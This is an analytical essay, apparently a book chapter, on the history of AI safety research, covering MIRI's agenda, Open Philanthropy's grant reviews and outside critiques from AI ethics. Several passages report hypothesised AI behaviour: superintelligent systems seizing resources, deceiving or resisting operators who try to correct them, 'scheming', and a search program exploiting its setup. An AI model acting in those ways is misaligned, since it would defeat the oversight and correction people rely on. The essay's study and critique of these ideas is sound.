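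Historical documents can settle part of the dispute over whether existential risk belongs under the name "safety". Engineers were using the word for physical harm long before the AI community adopted it, and organised work on existential risk from AI began by 2000. The concern therefore did not arrive with chatbots, and its supporters did not invent AI safety from nothing. But people who agree on this history can still disagree about whether an AI safety institute should work on bias, because that is a decision about responsibilities and money, which the earlier meaning of a word doesn't determine.

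*Whose Safety?* (2026) follows the scholars Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in tracing the AI safety movement to eugenics, through transhumanism and related ideologies. If they are right, there is good reason to check whose suffering the field's definitions leave out. But whether the movement descends from eugenics or from Turing doesn't affect how likely an AI takeover is.

History is useful for finding assumptions that a field has inherited. The idea that advanced AI will maximise expected value became central to AI safety in the 2000s, before today's language models existed. Burden and colleagues note that people don't obviously behave this way, so human-level intelligence doesn't require it. Researchers can now test how well the assumption describes real systems instead of taking it from older arguments.

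A history can also show why people dropped an alternative. In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed building advanced AI as many separate services, each with a limited task, instead of one general agent. Critics answered that many complex tasks don't divide neatly and that a single general system would probably be more competitive. Researchers can check these objections against newer systems. If cybernetics declined because its rivals controlled the grants, its decline is not evidence against Wiener's worry that machines could act too fast for people to correct them.

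## An agenda under review: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a technical research agenda in 2014. Two years later Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, paid experts to review some of the results. MIRI has since turned mainly to policy and public communication. Readers can therefore compare what MIRI promised in the agenda, what the reviewers expected of it and what happened.

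The institute's founders first aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by the institute's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and the institute switched to making AI safe around 2003. Burden and colleagues could not establish the date of the switch. Technical research became the main focus only in 2013.

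### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, imagined a superintelligent system that would seize resources in pursuit of almost any goal, as in the argument Burden and colleagues reconstructed. The system would also have reason to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change it. Their agenda was to work out how to build a system that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals, and how to make the system accept corrections, since its first version would contain mistakes.

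Soares and Fallenstein thought testing could not justify enough confidence in a superintelligent system. In a 2002 experiment, a search program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Instead, it turned tracks on a circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant would not have revealed this trick, and a superintelligent system could find much stranger ones.

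One of the agenda's problems was logical uncertainty. People can know exactly how a machine works and still not know what it will do, because working out the answer would take too long. Standard probability theory has no room for this. Let A be the axioms of arithmetic and C the claim that some very distant digit of π is 5. If C is true, A implies it, so:

P(C) ≥ P(A) = 1

If C is false, the same reasoning gives it a probability of 0. But someone who has not calculated the digit could reasonably give it a probability of 10%. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory of which such probabilities are reasonable and how they should change as a reasoner calculates more. An advanced AI would need to reason this way whenever it predicted the effects of a complicated plan or program.

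Another problem was how an AI could trust a smarter successor it had designed. If the AI could predict the successor's every action, the successor would be no smarter. The AI might argue that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's must be too because it reasons the same way. But Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that a consistent formal system capable of arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An AI that accepted only formal proofs could not approve a successor that used the same rules, although it could approve one with weaker rules. Soares and Fallenstein called reasoning about a smarter successor "Vingean reflection", after the writer Vernor Vinge.

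Soares and Fallenstein did not expect anyone to run the ideal solutions on a computer, and explained the value of these solutions by comparison with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches every possible sequence of moves. No computer can finish that search, but programmers can learn from the description what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of intelligence before anyone built a dangerous system.

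They also chose problems that few others were studying and that people could not safely leave to early AI systems. For example, an AI that already has reason to deceive its operators can't be trusted to work out how to make AI correctable. They admitted that the work might prove irrelevant, but considered that a risk of any early preparation.

### Starting from existing systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) instead focused on problems that were "ready for experimentation today" and sorted them by where the design goes wrong. Designers may choose the wrong objective, or choose the right one but find it impractical to check often. Even with the right objective, a system may behave badly because its training data is poor or because it tries something dangerous while learning.

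The two agendas overlapped. Both asked, for instance, how to make an AI achieve its goal with little effect on anything else. Soares and Fallenstein presented this as a puzzle: how can an AI avoid affecting the physical world when its own memory is physical? Amodei and colleagues proposed partial solutions and looked for ways they would fail:

- If designers penalise a robot for any difference from the room's original state, it will also try to stop other people from changing the room.
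- Designers could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. But suddenly doing nothing is not harmless if the robot is carrying a heavy box.
- Designers could penalise the robot's ability to influence its surroundings. One standard measure counts how many different outcomes the robot can bring about, so a button that cuts power to a million homes scores only one bit.

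Researchers can quickly test such ideas on simple learning systems, which is a big advantage over a theory of ideal reasoning. But a method that controls a cleaning robot may fail on a system that understands its designers. Amodei and colleagues expected the same basic problems to become more important as AI advanced. In 2016 MIRI supplemented its first agenda with a second, described in Taylor (2016), which has eight research areas aimed at advanced machine learning systems.

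### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy reviewed work from the first agenda while deciding how much money to give MIRI. It asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff so that Open Philanthropy could judge what further recruits might add. Four of the results concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth concerned systems that reason about their own reasoning.

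Two of the funder's four technical advisers reviewed each of the four papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student provided outside reviews. The remaining result was still confidential, so only one adviser, Paul Christiano, and a staff member, Daniel Dewey, assessed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safer AI. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare their impressions.

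They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress. The reviewers generally found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers thought, roughly, that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student could have produced the total output in one to three years.

The advisers also doubted that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance "particularly tentative", and some advisers thought versions of the research could be very valuable if pursued effectively.

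All four advisers (Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt) had also co-written *Concrete Problems*, as MIRI (2016) mentioned when it announced the grant. They were therefore judging an alternative to an approach they had just recommended. The outside reviewers partly guard against bias on the question of progress, but Open Philanthropy had not asked them how much the work would reduce AI risk, so the conclusion about relevance depends much more on the advisers. Christiano, however, had previously collaborated with MIRI and tended to be the most optimistic about its work.

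Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but settled on a single grant of $500,000. It made the grant partly because it was unsure of its own assessment of the research, which few people were qualified to judge, and partly because it wanted the field to include unusual approaches. It also credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right values long before most others did.

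### Predicting a bad review

Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, predicted the outside reviewers' verdicts before seeing them. He published his predictions with his replies in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

| Subject of the paper | Soares's chance of a "good" outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities for mathematical statements | 20% | Unimpressive |
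| Prediction when feedback may be delayed indefinitely | 8% | Unimpressive |
| Approximate answers to hard computations | 25% | Very mixed |
| Formal proofs about a system's own reasoning | 10% | Technically impressive |

These forecasts affect how much the reviews should change anyone's mind. Soares believed in the research, yet he gave the paper on delayed feedback a 92% chance of a lukewarm or bad review. If a sceptic would have put that chance at 100%, a reader who thinks the research is 50% likely to be good should drop only to about 48% after seeing such a review. A good review would be stronger evidence. If the sceptic gave it a 1% chance, against Soares's 8%, the same reader should rise to about 89%.

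However, outsiders can't easily assess a research programme whose supporters expect poor reviews whether or not it is succeeding. Open Philanthropy recognised this problem but saw no compelling alternative. The selection of papers may have made the problem worse. Soares considered the first two papers in the table a single result, because they were interesting for how their methods fitted together. He thought another paper, which the reviewers did not see, had at least a 40% chance of impressing them.

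Soares accepted many of the criticisms. One adviser argued that practical AI would use rough rules of thumb, so problems about formal proof probably wouldn't matter. Soares replied that a rule of thumb probably won't work well if it approximates a method that doesn't work. But he agreed that people were unlikely to have a principled understanding of the first smarter-than-human systems. Better theorems alone would not have settled what he saw as the real disagreement: how hard it would be to make such systems safe without that understanding, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI came first.

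### The larger grant

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced a further grant of $3.75 million over three years. The new rate of $1.25 million a year was two and a half times the previous one and close to the amount Open Philanthropy had rejected in 2016.

The main reason was a very positive review of "logical induction", the result that had been confidential. Logical induction combined the aims of the first two papers in the table. One presented a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relationships, such as that two contradictory statements can't both be true, and the other a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit of π appears. Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market and adjusts them so that no trader using a practical strategy can make unlimited profits without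 risking unlimited losses.

The reviewer was an outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. The reviewer's enthusiasm was weaker evidence because it came after a long search, and most of the advisers' arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research. But it was now more confident that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving extremely valuable. It had also made other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach.

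### What "largely failed" refers to

In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme and kept much of the work private. The programme aimed partly to find a practical basis for safe AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the repeated small adjustments by which developers train neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

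This statement concerned the later programme, not the 2014 agenda. The same update listed two theories closely related to the earlier agenda as MIRI's most interesting public work of the year. One of them, infra-Bayesianism, deals with reasoning when the true state of the world may not be among the possibilities considered. Soares did not know whether the 2017 project had failed because of poor execution, a difficult subject or a flawed theory. He also said the work had been too slow, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive.

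Bourgon wrote in the update that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed, and that MIRI thought researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. After ChatGPT's release, however, politicians and the public had taken the danger more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI therefore prioritised policy and communication over research, and sought an international agreement to stop progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

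A staff member, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence for regulators and company decision-makers was more urgently needed than philosophical arguments for the public. A commenter objected that perhaps only 10 to 20 people, many with similar assumptions, had tried original approaches to the problem, too few to conclude that research was hopeless.

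MIRI has continued in its new direction. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published an example of an international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. International Business Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026) reports that Soares, now MIRI's president, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 50%. He wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose systems.

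In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, MIRI employee Duncan Sabien gave his personal opinion that the early work on the 2014 agenda was a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of AI agents. He said a later research push had produced essentially nothing. His praise is compatible with the reviewers' doubts, since an idea can influence how researchers discuss a problem without giving developers a method they can use.

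### Which criticisms the outcome supports

The advisers' warning about deep learning has held up best. Today's most capable AI systems use deep learning, and developers built them without a theory of logical uncertainty. The theory could still prove useful, since the 20-year period does not end until 2036. But MIRI itself now doubts that technical research will produce results in time unless governments slow AI down.

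Open Philanthropy had also worried that MIRI had little practical experience with machine learning. The failure of a project that tried to avoid standard machine learning methods is consistent with that concern but doesn't confirm it, because Soares was unsure why the project failed.

The outcome leaves the agenda's central claim untested. Soares and Fallenstein argued that people could not safely build superintelligence without a theory of how it reasons. MIRI's failure to complete the theory doesn't show that people can do without it. If Soares and Fallenstein were right, the failure increases the danger, which is why MIRI responded by asking governments to stop the development of superintelligence. The success of less theoretical methods on present systems would not test the claim either, because the claim is about systems far more capable than people.

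That also makes MIRI's position hard to correct. A critic in the fundraiser discussion quoted Clara Collier's complaint that MIRI's conclusions had not changed since 2008, even though AI now works very differently from how Yudkowsky expected. Sabien answered that the argument had never depended on how developers would build AI. If so, the rise of deep learning doesn't refute the argument, but Yudkowsky's scepticism about neural networks is still a reason to put less trust in his more specific technical forecasts.

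Some researchers still think theory should come first. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) wants to define safety precisely and design systems with guarantees that researchers can analyse before the systems are used, as cryptographers do for codes. Like the 2014 agenda, it argues that testing can find failures but can't prove that important ones are absent. A guarantee that worked in a real AI system would show that formal methods can help, but it wouldn't show that MIRI had chosen the right problems.

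### Choosing priorities by agreement

MIRI's agenda came from one small group, whereas *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came from an April 2025 conference of researchers from companies, universities and public institutes in several countries, including the United States and China. The organisers drafted the document and revised it using the participants' comments. The final version covers assessing the risks of AI systems, developing systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release.

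This process makes one group's assumptions less likely to determine the agenda. But it favours topics that many people already accept, whereas Open Philanthropy supported MIRI partly because its approach was unusual. The *Consensus* concentrates on technical research and leaves out policy questions such as whether to halt AI development. Yet the best research priorities depend partly on policy. If advanced AI is five years away, a theory that takes 30 years to develop is of little use, but if a treaty delayed AI for decades, that theory could be one of the best investments.

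### Can people or AI judge safety research?

The 2016 reviewers had to judge research before anyone knew its results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied a similar skill in *TASTE*, which asks AI models to choose the better of two safety research proposals and compares their choices with experts' labels. The best model matched the labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for humans. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about 10 percentage points, so it may have done little better than guessing.

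This is a problem for plans to hand safety research over to AI. Soares and Fallenstein expected AI systems to do much of the later work but warned against delegating a task before people understood what they were asking for. An AI that can run experiments but can't tell which are worth doing would still need people to choose its projects.

The human figure also suggests that one expert's opinion is a weak basis for a large grant. If three judges each match the labels 77% of the time and make independent errors, their majority choice will match about 87% of the time:

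0.77³ + 3 × 0.77² × 0.23 ≈ 0.87

The improvement is smaller if the judges share assumptions, as Open Philanthropy's four advisers may have done after writing an agenda together. Even a perfect score would show only that a judge agrees with the experts who supplied the labels, not that the chosen proposals make AI safer. Testing that would require also funding some rejected proposals and comparing the results years later.

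## Outside critiques of the AI safety agenda

Some critics dispute the AI safety field's goals or how the safety community arrived at them, whereas reviewers who compare safety proposals usually take the goals as given. Many of these critics work on AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination, surveillance and automated decisions that people can't appeal. A few work in both AI ethics and AI safety.

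### Who decides what "safe" means

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson made the political objection in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a one-page editorial in *Science*. Lazar is a philosopher, and Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office. At the time, governments were turning to AI safety researchers for answers. Britain had just put £100 million into an AI taskforce and was planning an international summit. AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that deal with harm from existing systems.

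Lazar and Nelson thought the field's mainly technical agenda could not answer the critical questions, and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar explains that this approach means studying AI's risks as part of the wider social and technical systems AI belongs to.

A simple case shows what technical work leaves out. Suppose a company trains an AI system on ratings from 100 people. A proposed change gains one point from 90 of them and loses five points from the other ten. The average rating rises by:

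(90 × 1 − 10 × 5) ÷ 100 = 0.4

A system trained to maximise the average benefit to 100 people will make a change that helps 90 of them at the expense of the other ten if that raises the average. A better training method will make it do so more reliably, but can't determine whether the ten should be made worse off or who should have been among the 100. *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, a 2025 paper, raises a similar objection to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots on people's ratings. It recommends that people negotiate safety criteria in the setting where they use the system. It also welcomes a newer technique that shows raters the later consequences of an answer before they rate it. This should make the ratings better informed, although someone still has to choose the raters.

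Safety researchers reply that if nobody can make a powerful AI system follow any goal reliably, it hardly matters whose goal its makers chose. This is a good argument that technical work is necessary, but not that it is enough. A system that obeys its operators perfectly would give them more power, so solving the technical problem would make the political problem of whose goals it serves more urgent. Many people in the field evidently agree, since attendees at the 2026 summit on existential risk most wanted more resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power.

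In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), the safety researcher Andrew Critch told his colleagues that no research field, including technical alignment, is certain to help humanity. He described a strong drive among researchers to find one that is, so that they need not worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics.

Lazar and Nelson's word "only" goes too far, because some technical repairs, such as fixing a fault that exposes users' private messages, help no matter who is in charge. Their main point is still sound, though a one-page editorial had little room to explain what researchers should do differently. A workshop that Lazar helped organise in November 2023 began to address that question. According to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), it brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency. The Stanford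 McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society reports a practical suggestion from the researcher Rishi Bommasani, who thought outsiders needed to see much more of how companies develop AI before anyone could identify the best points for the public to intervene.

### What 383 papers can show

In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue on empirical grounds that treating AI safety as mainly about existential risk misdescribes the field. They also fear that this framing drives away researchers with other concerns, misleads the public, and makes people who doubt predictions of existential risk resist safety measures.

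To find out what AI safety researchers study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research, up to 1 November 2023. A paper had to mention AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for a stage in a system's life, such as design, training or removal. The search returned 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by starting from 11 influential works and tracing related papers. They then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, did not give safety as a clear motive, or applied only to one narrow use. That left 383 papers, about one in seven.

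| Type of risk | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on mislabelled or corrupted data | 110 |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a system reached its decision | 72 |
| System misspecification | Designers misunderstand what the system must do | 66 |
| Lack of control enforcement | A system's goals differ from people's preferences | 57 |
| Unsafe exploration | A robot tries something dangerous while learning | 54 |
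| Adversarial attacks | An attacker alters data to fool the system | 49 |
| Changing conditions | The world no longer resembles the training data | 47 |
| Undesirable behaviour | A system resists correction or cheats to gain reward | 20 |

The counts add up to 475 because some papers address several risks. The few papers directly about existential risk are in the smallest group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the papers by method. The largest group, 115 papers, developed and tested algorithms, while 15 were purely philosophical and only seven tested systems in the real world. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh concluded that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of aircraft, medicines and software.

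The review shows that a large body of peer-reviewed safety research deals with ordinary faults in present systems. It is much weaker evidence of what motivates the researchers, because its categories describe technical problems. A paper on how to inspect a model's reasoning counts under "lack of monitoring" even if the researcher wrote it out of fear of an AI takeover. Including "robust" among the search terms also brings in many papers on classifiers that cope with bad data, which helps explain why that group is the largest.

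The bigger difficulty is that much of the work on existential risk never reaches a journal. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Suppose 20 of the 383 papers are mainly about existential risk, and the search missed 600 other pieces of research, of which 360 are. The share in the sample is 5%, but the share in the whole field is:

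(20 + 360) ÷ (383 + 600) ≈ 39%

These figures are invented, but the two researchers' next project suggests that the omission mattered. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) added 1,397 papers, including preprints, from 35 organisations and various individual researchers. The original 383 made up only 22% of the enlarged collection. System misspecification replaced noise and outliers in first place, and words about catastrophic risk were among those that distinguished safety papers from ethics papers. Newer research and a different way of classifying papers may explain some of the change, but the earlier ranking evidently depended on where the researchers had looked.

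Researchers also disagree about what the count should measure. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a definition under which a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm caused by AI. By that standard, someone who removes racial bias from hiring software works on AI safety, and the field is as broad as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say. Fearnley and Habli might call this breadth concept creep. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) treats AI safety as a particular community. If Chen is right, papers by people with no connection to that community reveal little about its priorities.

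Chen also shows why a broader definition may not satisfy every critic. In November 2023, US Vice-President Kamala Harris said that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Many people welcomed this, but Chen points out that her speech still tied policy to the idea of "safe AI".

Counting papers can't determine how much attention existential risk deserves, because a serious but neglected danger would have few papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say they don't want to diminish the subject. They also worry that the existential framing provokes resistance, but their review didn't test this. Researchers could test it by giving one random group an argument about extinction and another an argument about present failures, then comparing the groups' support for the same safety law.

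### Money, forums and shared beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied the AI safety community's epistemic culture, meaning its shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to accept as true, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field. She had known its members for years as a tight-knit group on the edge of academic events in Berkeley, and she wanted to see how the money would affect the field.

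The team started by examining grants from the FTX Future Fund, Bankman-Fried's charity. In the Overthink podcast episode *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed also mentions interviews, as well as job listings from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. Princeton CITP, the university centre where the researchers worked, lists the four "sites" they analysed: online community-building, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

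Ahmed and her colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, chooses a career on the community's advice and takes a job at an AI company. The student then reads the forums for research ideas and may later help shape what the company and the public think about AI. At each stage, the people who judge the student's work share many of the same assumptions. Forecasting adds numbers that journalists and officials can quote. AI Impacts' surveys are an example, since a group worried about AI designed the questions and newspapers reported the 5%.

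The prizes can be hard to interpret as evidence. Nick Beckstead, then at the Future Fund, announced awards of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that informed the fund's basic assumptions about AI, or that a panel of superforecasters found informative. FTX went bankrupt before the contest ended, and he wrote that the fund was very unlikely to pay. Open Philanthropy held a similar competition in 2023 and, according to EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, awarded $225,000 to six entries. A rich funder that sets the questions can influence what people write about. But a funder that wanted to protect its beliefs would have little reason to offer up to $1.5 million for arguments against them. Deciding between these interpretations would require knowing whether the winning entries changed any grants.

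Ahmed's evidence about disclosure is easier to interpret. Some of the Future Fund's grants paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching to do research. The professors saw these as ordinary grants and did not look into the ideas behind them. When a philosopher asked Ahmed whether the community had disclosure rules like those for tobacco-funded research, she answered that it had the opposite, because she and her colleagues had seen forum posts advising people not to mention links to effective altruism. Funders could correct this by requiring disclosure, whatever anyone thinks about the danger of AI.

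It is less clear how widely the community's beliefs are shared. *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts. Many saw takeover by misaligned AI as the main threat, but the interviewer found more opposition to such standard views than expected. The sample is small, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), another write-up of the study, warns of selection bias. Still, Clarke and colleagues' larger survey of catastrophe scenarios also found wide disagreement. These results are stronger evidence against uniform conclusions than against a common culture, because people who disagree about how AI might cause a catastrophe can still share the assumption that it might.

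Ahmed told Hendrix that the AI safety community's influence on policy and the media had been "extraordinarily effective". *Existential Risk*, a student thesis by Kalish that also treats AI safety as an epistemic community, argues that competition between the United States and China kept it from achieving lasting policy influence in either country between 2015 and 2024. The two accounts are compatible if the community is good at getting attention and officials' time but poor at getting laws that survive a change of government.

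### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

These findings explain how a belief spreads, but they do not show that it is false. A company can have a financial reason to warn about a real danger, as smoke alarm makers do with fires.

The origin of a belief does affect how much other people should learn from the fact that a community holds it. Suppose a reader gives AI a 10% chance of being very dangerous. If a careful, independent group would reach that conclusion 90% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false, the group's agreement should raise the reader's estimate to 50%. Now suppose that money and friendship would lead a different group to the same conclusion 60% of the time even if it were false. Its agreement should raise the estimate only to about 14%:

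(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

Ahmed's study is therefore a reason to give less weight to the community's consensus, but not to experiments and arguments that a sceptic can repeat or check. The same reasoning applies to other groups, including AI company employees who have a financial interest in believing their products are safe.

Ahmed also makes claims about the danger itself, and these need a different kind of evidence. She told Overthink that instructions for biological weapons had been on the internet for as long as it had existed, and that anyone who wanted to build one would still need a laboratory and materials. Whether AI makes such weapons easier to produce depends on how much it helps with the hardest steps, not on who pays for the research. She also wondered what people who expected either disaster or utopia within three to five years would say when the time was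 up. This is a fair test, and since she proposed it in 2024, the answer is due between 2027 and 2029. Still, she agreed with a friend who expected that things could "get really weird really soon", and she did not want to discard everything the community was doing.

One of Ahmed's complaints was that the community had stopped considering some solutions, such as not using AI for certain purposes at all. MIRI's campaign for an international halt is an exception. She acknowledged that some people wanted to stop AI development, but said they had relatively little money.

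The study appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Its editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they gathered papers that had struggled to find a publisher and had the authors review one another's work. Metcalf said that earlier reviewers had discouraged some authors from naming power or from sounding negative about computer scientists. Those mainstream reviewers may have been unfair, but safety researchers also complain about mainstream reviewers. Any weakness that comes from relying on like-minded reviewers applies to this special issue as well as to safety research, and both should be judged by their evidence.

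### The argument over insularity

Some of the later debate was among people sympathetic to AI safety. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that left universities and built its own system of training, funding and publication. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which is also Transformer's main funder, had given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. METR, whose measurements have driven many recent forecasts, has hired people from the field's funders, and its founder came from a leading AI company. Many researchers in London and the San Francisco area also work, live and socialise together.

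Researchers defend posting their work on forums mainly because it is fast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that even the quickest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Conventional peer review in computer science also relies on unpaid, overworked reviewers, and so many now hand the job to ChatGPT that one large conference has formally condemned the practice. A researcher who posts on a forum, by contrast, may get detailed public comments within hours.

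The history of *AI 2027* supports this defence. Within about two months, titotal published a critique of its timelines model, and few journal reviewers would have looked for bugs in the code. But this was one critic's voluntary work on an unusually famous project, and most forum posts attract no such attention.

Language researchers complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, ignore the established literature and "rediscover" its methods. Another group compared experiments on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, with ape-language research from 50 years ago. They took the risk of scheming seriously, but warned that a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect dangerous AI may read too much into a model's behaviour.

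David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, once listed the reasons safety researchers gave him for avoiding academic publication. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, did not know how to write academic papers, or were too busy. Only the last reason has much to do with speed. Even when speed matters, a funder could let researchers post a result immediately and pay outside specialists to review it later, much as Open Philanthropy paid professors to review MIRI's papers in 2016.

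Outside review would do less about pressure inside companies, because a journal can't review a paper that a company never releases. A former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff checking papers for unflattering implications, and said that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances. He said the process affected which projects people were willing to take on. A former researcher there said the company set a far lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its harms.

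Insularity may also make it harder to persuade the public. A reader who replied to the article on Transformer thought that researchers had spent so long talking to each other that they no longer knew how to address anyone else. In the reader's view, they published raw technical papers and appealed to billions of future lives but told few human stories. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* illustrates the distance between insiders and other people by comparing their reactions to violence aimed at Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. People in the AI world quickly condemned it, while many people online celebrated. Social media posts are a poor sample of public opinion, but they suggest that anger about AI exists well beyond the safety community and may take forms the community doesn't want.

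### Catastrophe by accumulation

In 2023 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said his concerns about AI were different from those of the ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that separating the two kinds of concern is a mistake. In what she calls the decisive view, an existential catastrophe is a sudden event, typically caused by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative view, many smaller harms from AI weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

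Some arithmetic shows how this could work. Suppose a century brings ten major shocks, such as wars, pandemics and financial crashes, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing permanent collapse. The chance that at least one does so is about 1%. If AI has damaged trust and infrastructure enough to raise the chance to 1% per shock, the total becomes:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

The overall risk could rise tenfold even if no single harm threatened humanity. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows why the size of each harm is a poor guide to their combined effect.

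Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a story set in 2035, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER" after its elements: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. People can no longer tell real videos from fakes. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power networks. Governments watch their citizens, and trading programs make markets unstable. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and riots follow. Because people no longer trust the media or their governments, nobody can organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

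Like any vignette, the story is very unlikely to happen exactly as described, but the harms could combine in many other ways. The hypothesis differs from Christiano's gradual scenario in *What failure looks like* because it does not require AI systems to pursue the wrong goals. People could cause most of the damage by misusing systems that work as designed. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all earlier discussion concerned sudden events, and respondents to Clarke and colleagues' survey gave Christiano's gradual scenario as much weight as the sudden ones.

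One of two objections Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's societies depend on each other far more, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. But those economies recovered, which counts against her. The pandemic shows that a local crisis can spread worldwide, but not that a worldwide collapse would be permanent, as it would have to be to count as existential.

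The other objection is that nobody can track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers this complexity an advantage because it makes researchers examine how real institutions depend on each other. She proposes computer simulations of the feedback between AI and social systems. These could show which connections matter most, but their forecasts would be sensitive to assumptions about how strong each feedback is, as the *AI 2027* models were. Kasirzadeh also sees no inherent reason why the accumulative route would be less likely than the decisive one. This does not imply that they are equally likely, and she does not give a probability for either.

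The distinction has practical consequences even without a numerical estimate. Kasirzadeh thinks a treaty and a central authority may suit the danger of a sudden takeover, while slow damage calls for many local bodies, like environmental agencies, that notice problems early. She also recommends against connecting every important system to the same powerful AI. This seems sensible on either view, since separation limits what a hostile system can reach and how far an ordinary failure can spread.

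Kasirzadeh's argument gives people who worry about extinction a reason to support work on misinformation and surveillance. It is less comfortable for people who already do that work. Biased hiring software is unjust even if it adds nothing to the risk of collapse, but a funder who cared only about existential risk might then drop the subject. Kasirzadeh partly avoids this problem by saying that not every project needs a direct link to existential risk. She suggests keeping a regularly updated checklist of how projects help reduce that risk.

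### Problems that ethics and safety researchers share

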